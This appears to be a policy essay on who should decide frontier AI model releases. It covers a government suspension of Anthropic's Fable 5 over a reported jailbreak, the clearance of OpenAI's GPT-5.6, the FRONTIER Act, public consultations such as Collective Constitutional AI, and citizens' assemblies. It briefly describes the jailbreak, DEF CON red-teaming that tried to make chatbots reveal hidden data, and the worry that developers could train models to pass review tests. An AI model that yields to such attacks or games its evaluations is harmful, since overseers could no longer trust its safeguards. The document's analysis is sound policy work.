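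The order also says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

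The president made this decision, and his published reason was that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. The order does not provide for public notice, comment or hearings. It also states that it creates no right anyone could enforce against the government.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government took two models off the market. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* explains that the company could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone.

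According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence. It reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but the government published no findings that anyone could use to check Anthropic's account.

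The Center for AI Safety cites reports that Amazon found the jailbreak. Sexton says the officials Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations of Fable. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so one part of the government may have acted without knowing what another had learned.

This episode still gives some support to the case for public authority. The government stopped a model worldwide within hours, against the developer's wishes. No consultation or citizens' panel could have done that. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed would have been very valuable.

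But the government had also been fighting with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Sexton asks whether a similar phone call about GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. Because the government published no criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sincerely about security or vindictive.

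The suspension also shows a limit of the argument from elections. Anthropic said that it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. The directive was aimed at foreigners, who cannot vote in US elections and so could not replace the officials who had cut them off.

In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". Anthropic cited a new system for detecting and blocking jailbreak attempts as the reason. Sexton complains that the administration did not explain its decision or say what changes had made the model safe.

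Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. A letter from Lutnick reportedly says the company agreed to collaborate with the government on future releases and to notify it of malicious activity. The government and the company settled these terms between themselves, and the public had no part in the suspension or its end.

### The limited release and clearance of GPT-5.6

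OpenAI had meanwhile accepted restrictions without a formal order. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

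The preview began on 26 June. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of customers with the government, which gave feedback on them. OpenAI said the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, the model had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced a working one. Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. So company review would have allowed a wider release, and the government's request added a stage to the schedule. OpenAI complied but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the "long-term default".

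On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had tested the model further, and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced that night that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July.

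A White House official disputed that there had been any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

This denial is a problem for anyone who relies on elections to hold the government accountable for release decisions. If the official was right, OpenAI chose to wait, and voters have no government decision to judge. If the source was right, the government cleared a model through a process that is not mandatory under the president's own order. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion, because the Commerce Department had forced its main competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics were concerned about the lack of published criteria and of any way to appeal. The public had no part in the request, the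 choice of early customers or the decision to end the preview.

### The unpublished review framework

The framework that the June order called for could have replaced these improvised decisions with known rules. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

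The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only companies taking part in the process will receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

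Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Sources quoted in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which is odd if the aim is to catch dangers before release, since nobody can recall an open model afterward. A day later, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the exclusion might not last.

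Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that national security was at stake and that the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees none for hiding how the programme works. He seems right. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn from them which abilities officials worry about. But neither would gain much from knowing how long a review lasts, who qualifies as a trusted partner or what happens when a developer disagrees with the result. The government could also publish dated versions of the document as it changes, as Anthropic does with its safety framework.

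One objection to the secrecy concerns competition. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry fears that companies left out will not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. If they don't, the secrecy would also make the reviews less useful for security.

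Others worry about abuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* suggests that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic one, or that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank, which opposes the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Critics on the right have similar complaints. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the June order as an involuntary preapproval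 system in practice.

The most serious objection to this argument is that voters can't judge a government by criteria they are not allowed to read. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, makes a related point in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). She would put oversight of AI in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, instead of in the national security apparatus.

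On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework and called for the government to develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House still had not published it on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), and there is no sign that it has done so since. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its release.

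On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. They are to work with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But their report will cover AI policy in general, and the announcement gives these groups no role in reviewing particular models. The White House Accord doesn't give them one either. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

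### Fixing government review by law

A statute could answer many of these complaints, because legislators would debate the criteria in public and courts could enforce them. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already regulate developers of advanced models. In the United States, Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, and Third Way has proposed mandatory vetting. The table compares what each law or proposal offers the public before a release. "Notice" means information about the model or the decision, "comment" means a right to submit views that the decider must consider, and "hearing" means a chance to argue a case before the decider.

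| Law or proposal | Can government stop a release? | Public notice | Public comment | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | A list of models with systemic risk, but no advance notice of each release | None on a particular release | None |
| California's SB 53 | No | The developer's safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time of release | None on a particular release | None |
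| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Much the same as in California, plus a redacted annual audit | On the general rules only | None, though developers can have one |
| Third Way's proposal | Yes, if the model fails its review | Safety evaluations "as transparent as practicable" | None proposed | None proposed |

The EU does not require developers to get approval before a release, but its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Civil society groups helped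 draft the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance, which gave the groups some influence over the general standards but no say in a particular release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public can also report incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks. However, each developer writes its own framework and can change it.

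The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further. Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in committee in early September. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. According to Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

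The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive every order, but the summary mentions no right for users or other affected people to take part.

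These rules would have changed the Fable case a good deal. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the evidence was a few minor software flaws, as Anthropic described it, it probably would not have met that definition. Even with stronger evidence, officials would have had to state the basis for their order and what Anthropic must do to end it.

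The bill might have made less difference to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI accepted a request from federal officials. The bill would make emergency orders the only way for those officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But unless courts treated such requests as restrictions, officials could keep making them without publishing reasons.

The public would have its clearest role in making the general rules. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts all regulations under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, which generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider comments from anyone interested and explain the final version. People could use their comments to argue for stricter minimum standards in developers' safety frameworks. This is close to what Himmelreich recommends, since the administration still decides but has to do so more openly.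 In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, also credits researchers, experts and civil society advocates with helping to improve an earlier draft.

The bill is much weaker on overrides. A developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish a justification, but it has up to 30 days after the change to do so. A company could loosen a stage condition, release a model under the new version and explain the change to the public afterwards. The bill would also stop states from adding their own requirements on the risks, audits and incident reports it covers, so California could not fill this gap with a stricter law.

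Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. He proposes that every frontier model should have to pass a review, that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should get access first, and that any decision to release or block a model should be time-limited and as reversible as possible. He suggests CAISI or independent verification organisations as reviewers. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but a White House could interfere with its decisions, and its budget is only $15 million, which he would raise to at least $100 million. Private assessors might be more insulated from politics, but the developers they assess would pay them, so they could end up approving models without proper scrutiny.

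Sexton describes the main question for reviewers as "Is this model safe to release?", which is only partly a technical question. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help with an attack, but they have no special authority on how much danger other people should accept in return for better software or faster medical research. An agency could settle that general question in advance, after public hearings like those that regulators in other fields hold, and then apply the answer to each model without delaying its tests. Sexton wants the public to be able to understand the reviewers' decisions, but he does not propose giving it any part in setting the standard.

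## The case for company-run public consultation

Supporters of company-run consultation think the developer itself should ask people how much risk they would accept in return for what a model can do, and then decide whether to release it.

The main argument for company-run consultation is reach. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and that Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly as many. No government can put a question to that many people in the same week. A company can also ask people in any country where it has users, including the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June. It can change its product as soon as it has the answers, without waiting for a bill like the FRONTIER Act to pass.

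Consultation may also improve the product. In a policy memo on its own experiment, Anthropic argues that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design.

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2022. The table summarises the main exercises. The information on OpenAI's grants and Meta's forums comes from Landemore, who advised the OpenAI programme, and the rest comes from the organisers' own reports.

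| Exercise | Question | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forums, 2022–24 | How should Meta handle bullying in virtual reality? Later, how should chatbots treat their users? | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022, then over 1,000 in each of two forums on AI | Online discussion in small groups |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | How could a developer gather public views on AI? | 10 teams, which OpenAI picked from nearly 1,000 applicants | Each team built a prototype |
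| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | 1,002 American adults from a survey company's panel | Voting on short statements and adding new ones |
| OpenAI's collective alignment work, 2025 | Which of four answers to a sensitive prompt is best? | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English | Ranking the answers and explaining why |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | What do you want from AI, and what worries you? | 80,508 Claude users who accepted an open invitation | A conversation with an AI interviewer |

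### From public statements to a trained model

Collective Constitutional AI is the best documented of these exercises. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say over technology. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a list of principles called a "constitution". Its employees had written the existing list, and the experiment tested what would happen if members of the public wrote one instead.

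For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited a sample that matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography. The organisers then admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because many submissions in pilots without this filter were confused or off-topic. So the sample represented people who already followed the subject, at a time when only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT.

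Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and anyone who had voted on 30 could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to carry out through a constitution, leaving 275. A typical participant had voted on only 30 to 40 statements, so nobody approved the list as a whole.

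To choose among the 275, the organisers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, and each statement's score was the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by that in the other:

GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 95% of the larger group but only half of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.475, even though nearly four in five participants overall support the statement. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment's results but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this concern, since a large group cannot give a statement a high score if most of the smaller group rejects it.

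Keeping only the statements that nearly everyone accepts also removes the questions on which people disagree most. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. This may not matter much for a chatbot's manners, but a release decision often depends on a conflict of this kind between people who want a tool and people who fear it, and the method cannot settle that conflict.

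The organisers set the cut-off by counting the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. There were 95, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements were included. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Ten statements about bias and objectivity became four principles, so an idea that many people had submitted lost some of its weight. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), its account of the project, Anthropic says it was not sure this was the right choice.

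The consultation produced a public constitution of 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) described the limited overlap as a sign of how removed Silicon Valley can be from everyone else.

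Anthropic then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. An AI grader picked the answer in each pair that better fit a principle, and the model learned from these choices. Since only the constitutions differed, any systematic difference between the models should come from the principles.

Most of the differences were small. The public model scored 72.3% on a test of general knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test for stereotypes, especially for disability and physical appearance. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the standard model said it had no view.

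Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report that the standard model scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. They call this difference barely statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier account reported no significant difference.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It gives weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked, because nobody measured how closely it followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that this still had to be investigated. All these results come from small models from 2023, so they provide little evidence of how current models would respond to the same training.

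Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3 says that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the exercise. But the company did not repeat the process for the new constitution it published in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote that one with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

### What the other exercises led to

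When OpenAI announced the Democratic Inputs grants, it said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, at least for now. Landemore writes that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. It did help establish a line of work inside the company, and OpenAI later ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

The larger study of August 2025 concerned the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each prompt, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual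 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A researcher and automated tools turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two changes that had public support, which would have allowed erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences.

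OpenAI had reasons for caution, since its reviewers considered risks that a person ranking four answers would not see, such as whether a permissive rule could enable mass manipulation. The company also acknowledged that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But OpenAI chose the prompts and never showed participants the final proposals, so they had no chance to reconsider with these risks in mind.

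Meta's forums gave people more opportunity to think. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run them, using a method in which participants answer the same questions before and after discussing them. In the 2023 forum on generative AI, most participants accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, provided it told users. A result like this can guide a product team, but Meta had not committed to following it. Landemore describes the AI forums as one-off pilots measuring sentiment and wants Meta to replace them with a standing institution.

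Anthropic's interviews had by far the most participants. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to an AI interviewer, which asked set questions and followed up on the answers. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the largest group, 19%, most wanted help to do better work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and the loss of human autonomy (22%). The company said the findings would inform how it builds Claude and announced a follow-up study on whether Claude improves people's wellbeing, but it did not announce a specific change to the model.

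In these interviews, Anthropic heard from more than 80,000 people in a week but published the results about three months later. A multiple-choice question about a single release would take far less time to analyse than open-ended conversations in 70 languages.

### Whether any of them governed a release

All five exercises were about how AI products should behave, what people want from them or how to ask the public for its views. In the organisers' reports and Landemore's account, no company asked participants whether to release a model, who should get it first or what safeguards it should have before the next stage of release.

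Collective Constitutional AI deliberately left out questions about release. Huang and colleagues state that their method does not address public input into governance decisions, and they worry that people might wrongly think it suitable for that purpose. One participant proposed that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". The moderators removed this proposal, although who should have access is part of any release decision. They had some reason to, since a list of principles for choosing between answers cannot control who opens an account. But the removal meant that other participants never got to vote on a question about release that a member of the public had raised.

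OpenAI's study came closest, because whether to offer erotica in ChatGPT is a decision about which functions to release. In October 2025, two months after OpenAI declined to adopt the participants' preference, Altman announced that the company would allow erotic content for adults. He defended the plan by saying OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) gives commercial and technical reasons, including a shift towards business customers and trouble removing references to incest and bestiality during testing. Participants' views may have played some part in the October announcement, but they did not determine whether the feature was released.

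Anthropic has also asked the public about the pace of AI development, in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans conducted in November and December 2025 and published the following June (Anthropic, 2026). When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of respondents put "prioritize safety over growth" among their top three choices, and 27% chose slowing development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey.

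Anthropic already had these answers when it released Fable 5 in June, but they concern AI in general, so it could not use them to judge whether the model was ready. Before the launch, it had to decide how many harmless requests the safeguards would block in exchange for better protection, and it could have asked the same panel how many its members would accept.

The survey also weakens the argument from reach. About 6% of Americans used AI every day at work and in their personal lives. They trusted AI companies more than other Americans did and were much less likely to want development slowed or stopped. A poll inside a chatbot app would reach these people far more often than those who avoid AI, so it would probably make an early release look more popular than it is. A company can avoid this by paying for a representative sample, as Anthropic did with YouGov, but then it gives up the advantage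 of its hundreds of millions of users.

### Public red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before malicious users do. In public red-teaming, the attackers include volunteers from outside the company and its usual contractors. At the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers misbehave. Their tasks included getting a model to produce false statements or reveal a hidden credit card number.

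The case for public participation in testing rests on the variety of people involved. A Yoruba speaker or a nurse may notice a harmful answer that a security engineer in San Francisco would miss. Public testing is also more directly connected to release than any survey so far, since Anthropic cited its bug bounty when it said that Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough.

But the testers had no say in how strong the safeguards needed to be. They supplied evidence, and Anthropic decided what it proved. A tester who fails to break a model helps the company make its case for release, even if she thinks the release is a bad idea. Taking part in red-teaming is therefore not consent to what the company does next, and a developer that counts its testers as public support misuses their work.

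### Why company staff rarely use participatory methods

Companies do little public consultation, which is odd if it is so easy for them. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published *Going Public*, a study of this problem. Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and subject experts about how commercial AI labs understand public participation and what hinders it.

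The interviewees generally approved of participation and thought it could make AI more beneficial to society, but they described several obstacles. It took a lot of money and staff time. Within a lab, it tended to be the work of individuals or teams with little connection to one another. Some interviewees worried about exploiting participants, who might give their time and experience to a profitable company and get little back. Labs had no incentive to be open about the participation they carried out. It was hard to know whom to involve when a system had no clear context of use, a particular problem for general-purpose models. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

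Twelve interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is, and the study came out before most of the exercises described here. Some of its findings are out of date, because companies now publish their consultations prominently and AI interviewers have greatly reduced the cost of talking to each person. Others still seem right. Anthropic doubted that it could have trained the public model without close help from the developers who invented the technique, so a team that wants to act on public input has to compete for the time of some of the company's most sought-after staff. Their time would be hardest to get just before a launch.

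### The charge of market research

Sceptics can say that a company asking its users what they want is doing market research, and that calling it participation makes ordinary business sound democratic. Some evidence supports them. Anthropic introduced its interview tool as a step in understanding "the wants and needs of our users", an aim any consumer business might have. Only people with Claude accounts could take part in the December interviews, and the first question was about what AI could do for them.

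Collective Constitutional AI has a better reply than most. The Collective Intelligence Project, one of its organisers, argues that the public needs a say in how models behave because AI will affect how people work and communicate on a mass scale. That reason applies to everybody, whether or not they are customers, and the organisers recruited participants on that basis. They also published their data, their code and a list of their own subjective choices, so that outsiders could check how statements became principles. A company doing market research would normally keep such material from competitors. OpenAI released its participants' rankings too, and Anthropic published the finding that only 15% of Americans trust companies like it.

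Openness answers only part of the charge. The organisers told participants in Collective Constitutional AI that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". That part turned out to be small, and Anthropic was free to decide its size after seeing the answers. Huang and colleagues recognise the danger, writing that they do not take lightly the responsibility of invoking public will to justify a model's principles, and they avoid claiming that their participants spoke for the whole American public.

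Consultation would differ most clearly from market research if it asked a question whose answer could cost the company money. Before skipping a stage, a developer could put the choice to a representative sample that includes people who don't use its products, publish the result before deciding, and explain its reasons if it went ahead despite the sample's opposition. This would still be only consultation, at L1 of the Democracy Levels, but a company that ignored the answer would have to do so publicly. None of the exercises so far has put a company in that position.

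## The case for citizens' assemblies

When a company consults the public, it chooses the question and can ignore the answer. Advocates of citizens' assemblies would instead turn to people chosen by lot.

One argument for citizens' assemblies is that their members have less to gain from the decision than executives or elected officials do. Executives hold shares in the company whose model they are judging, and elected officials have to think about donors and the next election. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, points out in Denizen's podcast episode *Citizens' Assemblies* that assembly members cannot be re-elected. They need no campaign money, so lobbyists have less to offer them. Some members could still have a financial interest, since many people own technology shares through a pension and an Anthropic employee could be selected by lot. But organisers can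 exclude anyone with a large conflict of interest, which a company cannot do with its own executives.

Ordinary people are also well placed to make the value judgement in a release decision. Once engineers have estimated how many harmless biology questions a filter will block and how much harder it will make an attack, someone has to decide how many students it is acceptable to block in order to obstruct one attacker. A bus driver's opinion on that should count as much as an engineer's. DemNext's *AI Governance* concludes that technology companies, experts or politicians alone cannot answer such political questions. It adds that choosing participants by lottery lets the responsibility rotate, and that deliberation may slow decisions just enough to take safety into account.

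A poll could also collect people's values far more cheaply, but the legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may evaluate different proposals. Anthropic's survey showed that many Americans put safety before growth, but not how many of them would have delayed Fable 5 for another month of testing, or what they would have thought after hearing from a hospital that wanted the model to find flaws in its software. An assembly can ask its members both questions and give them time to change their minds.

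### How selection by lot works

*Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes the aim as a small-scale copy of the population, drawn so that everyone has a roughly equal chance of selection. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure is typical.

1. **Invitation.** The organisers write to 10,000 addresses picked at random. Suppose that 400 people volunteer and state their age, gender, education and region.
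2. **Stratified draw.** A computer picks 100 of the 400 at random, within quotas that match the population. If 60% of adults have no degree but only 120 of the volunteers lack one, the computer must take 60 of those 120 and 40 of the 280 graduates. A volunteer without a degree then has a one in two chance of a seat, and a graduate has a one in seven chance.
3. **Evidence.** Members hear from experts and from people on different sides of the question, and can ask for more witnesses.
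4. **Deliberation.** They discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who keep a few confident speakers from taking over, and draft recommendations.
5. **Vote.** They vote on each recommendation, often with a threshold well above half.

The invitation is the weak point, because nobody volunteered from 9,600 of the households in this example. Quotas can correct only for traits that organisers ask about, such as education. If people who fear AI are more willing to give up several weekends to discuss it, the assembly will be more fearful than the country. Organisers can reduce this problem by also asking volunteers how they feel about AI and setting a quota for that, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 for concern about climate change.

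The evidence stage is also open to manipulation. The developer holds most of the evidence in a release decision, so an assembly that heard only from the developer would have to rely on the company's own account when judging its case for release.

### What 100 people can represent

A group that makes up 5% of the population will have five members, on average, in an assembly of 100. With a simple lottery and no quotas, each seat has a 95% chance of going to somebody else, so the chance that the group gets no seat at all is:

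0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The group will almost certainly get at least one seat, but it has about a 12% chance of getting two or fewer. Smaller groups do much worse, as the table shows.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no member among 40 | Chance of no member among 100 | Chance of no member among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 67% | 37% | 0.004% |
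| 0.1% | 96% | 90% | 37% |

In a 100-seat assembly, a quota can guarantee five seats to a group that makes up 5% of the population, but five people cannot show how opinion divides among the 17 million Americans in such a group. Quotas can also cover only a few characteristics at once. Two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and five regions already make 120 combinations, more than the number of seats. People affected by a release in unusual ways, such as the few who maintain a widely used piece of open-source software, will therefore usually have to take part as witnesses.

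The size of the assembly also limits how reliably a close vote reflects what the public would decide. If 55% of the population would favour a release after hearing the same evidence, there is still about a 13% chance that most of a random 100 would oppose it. A high threshold makes it much less likely that a release is approved by chance. If the population were evenly split, the chance of 75 or more members voting for release would be less than one in a million. An assembly that decides on releases should therefore need a large majority to act, and somebody has to settle beforehand whether the model stays restricted or goes ahead if the vote falls short.

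### Landemore and Tang's assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress, Landemore and Tang argued for a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs.

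Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the heads of the leading American companies agree on slowing down but don't do it. American companies and officials resist binding rules, arguing that China would win, while Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. Many people see this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang think it is closer to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he goes after a hare only if he doubts that the others will stay.

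Suppose a developer values the outcome at 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds. Good evidence that its rival is slowing down would therefore be enough for the developer to do the same without being forced.

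Now suppose it values racing ahead alone at 5. Racing then has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p*, so even perfect evidence of the rival's restraint would not change its choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it takes penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

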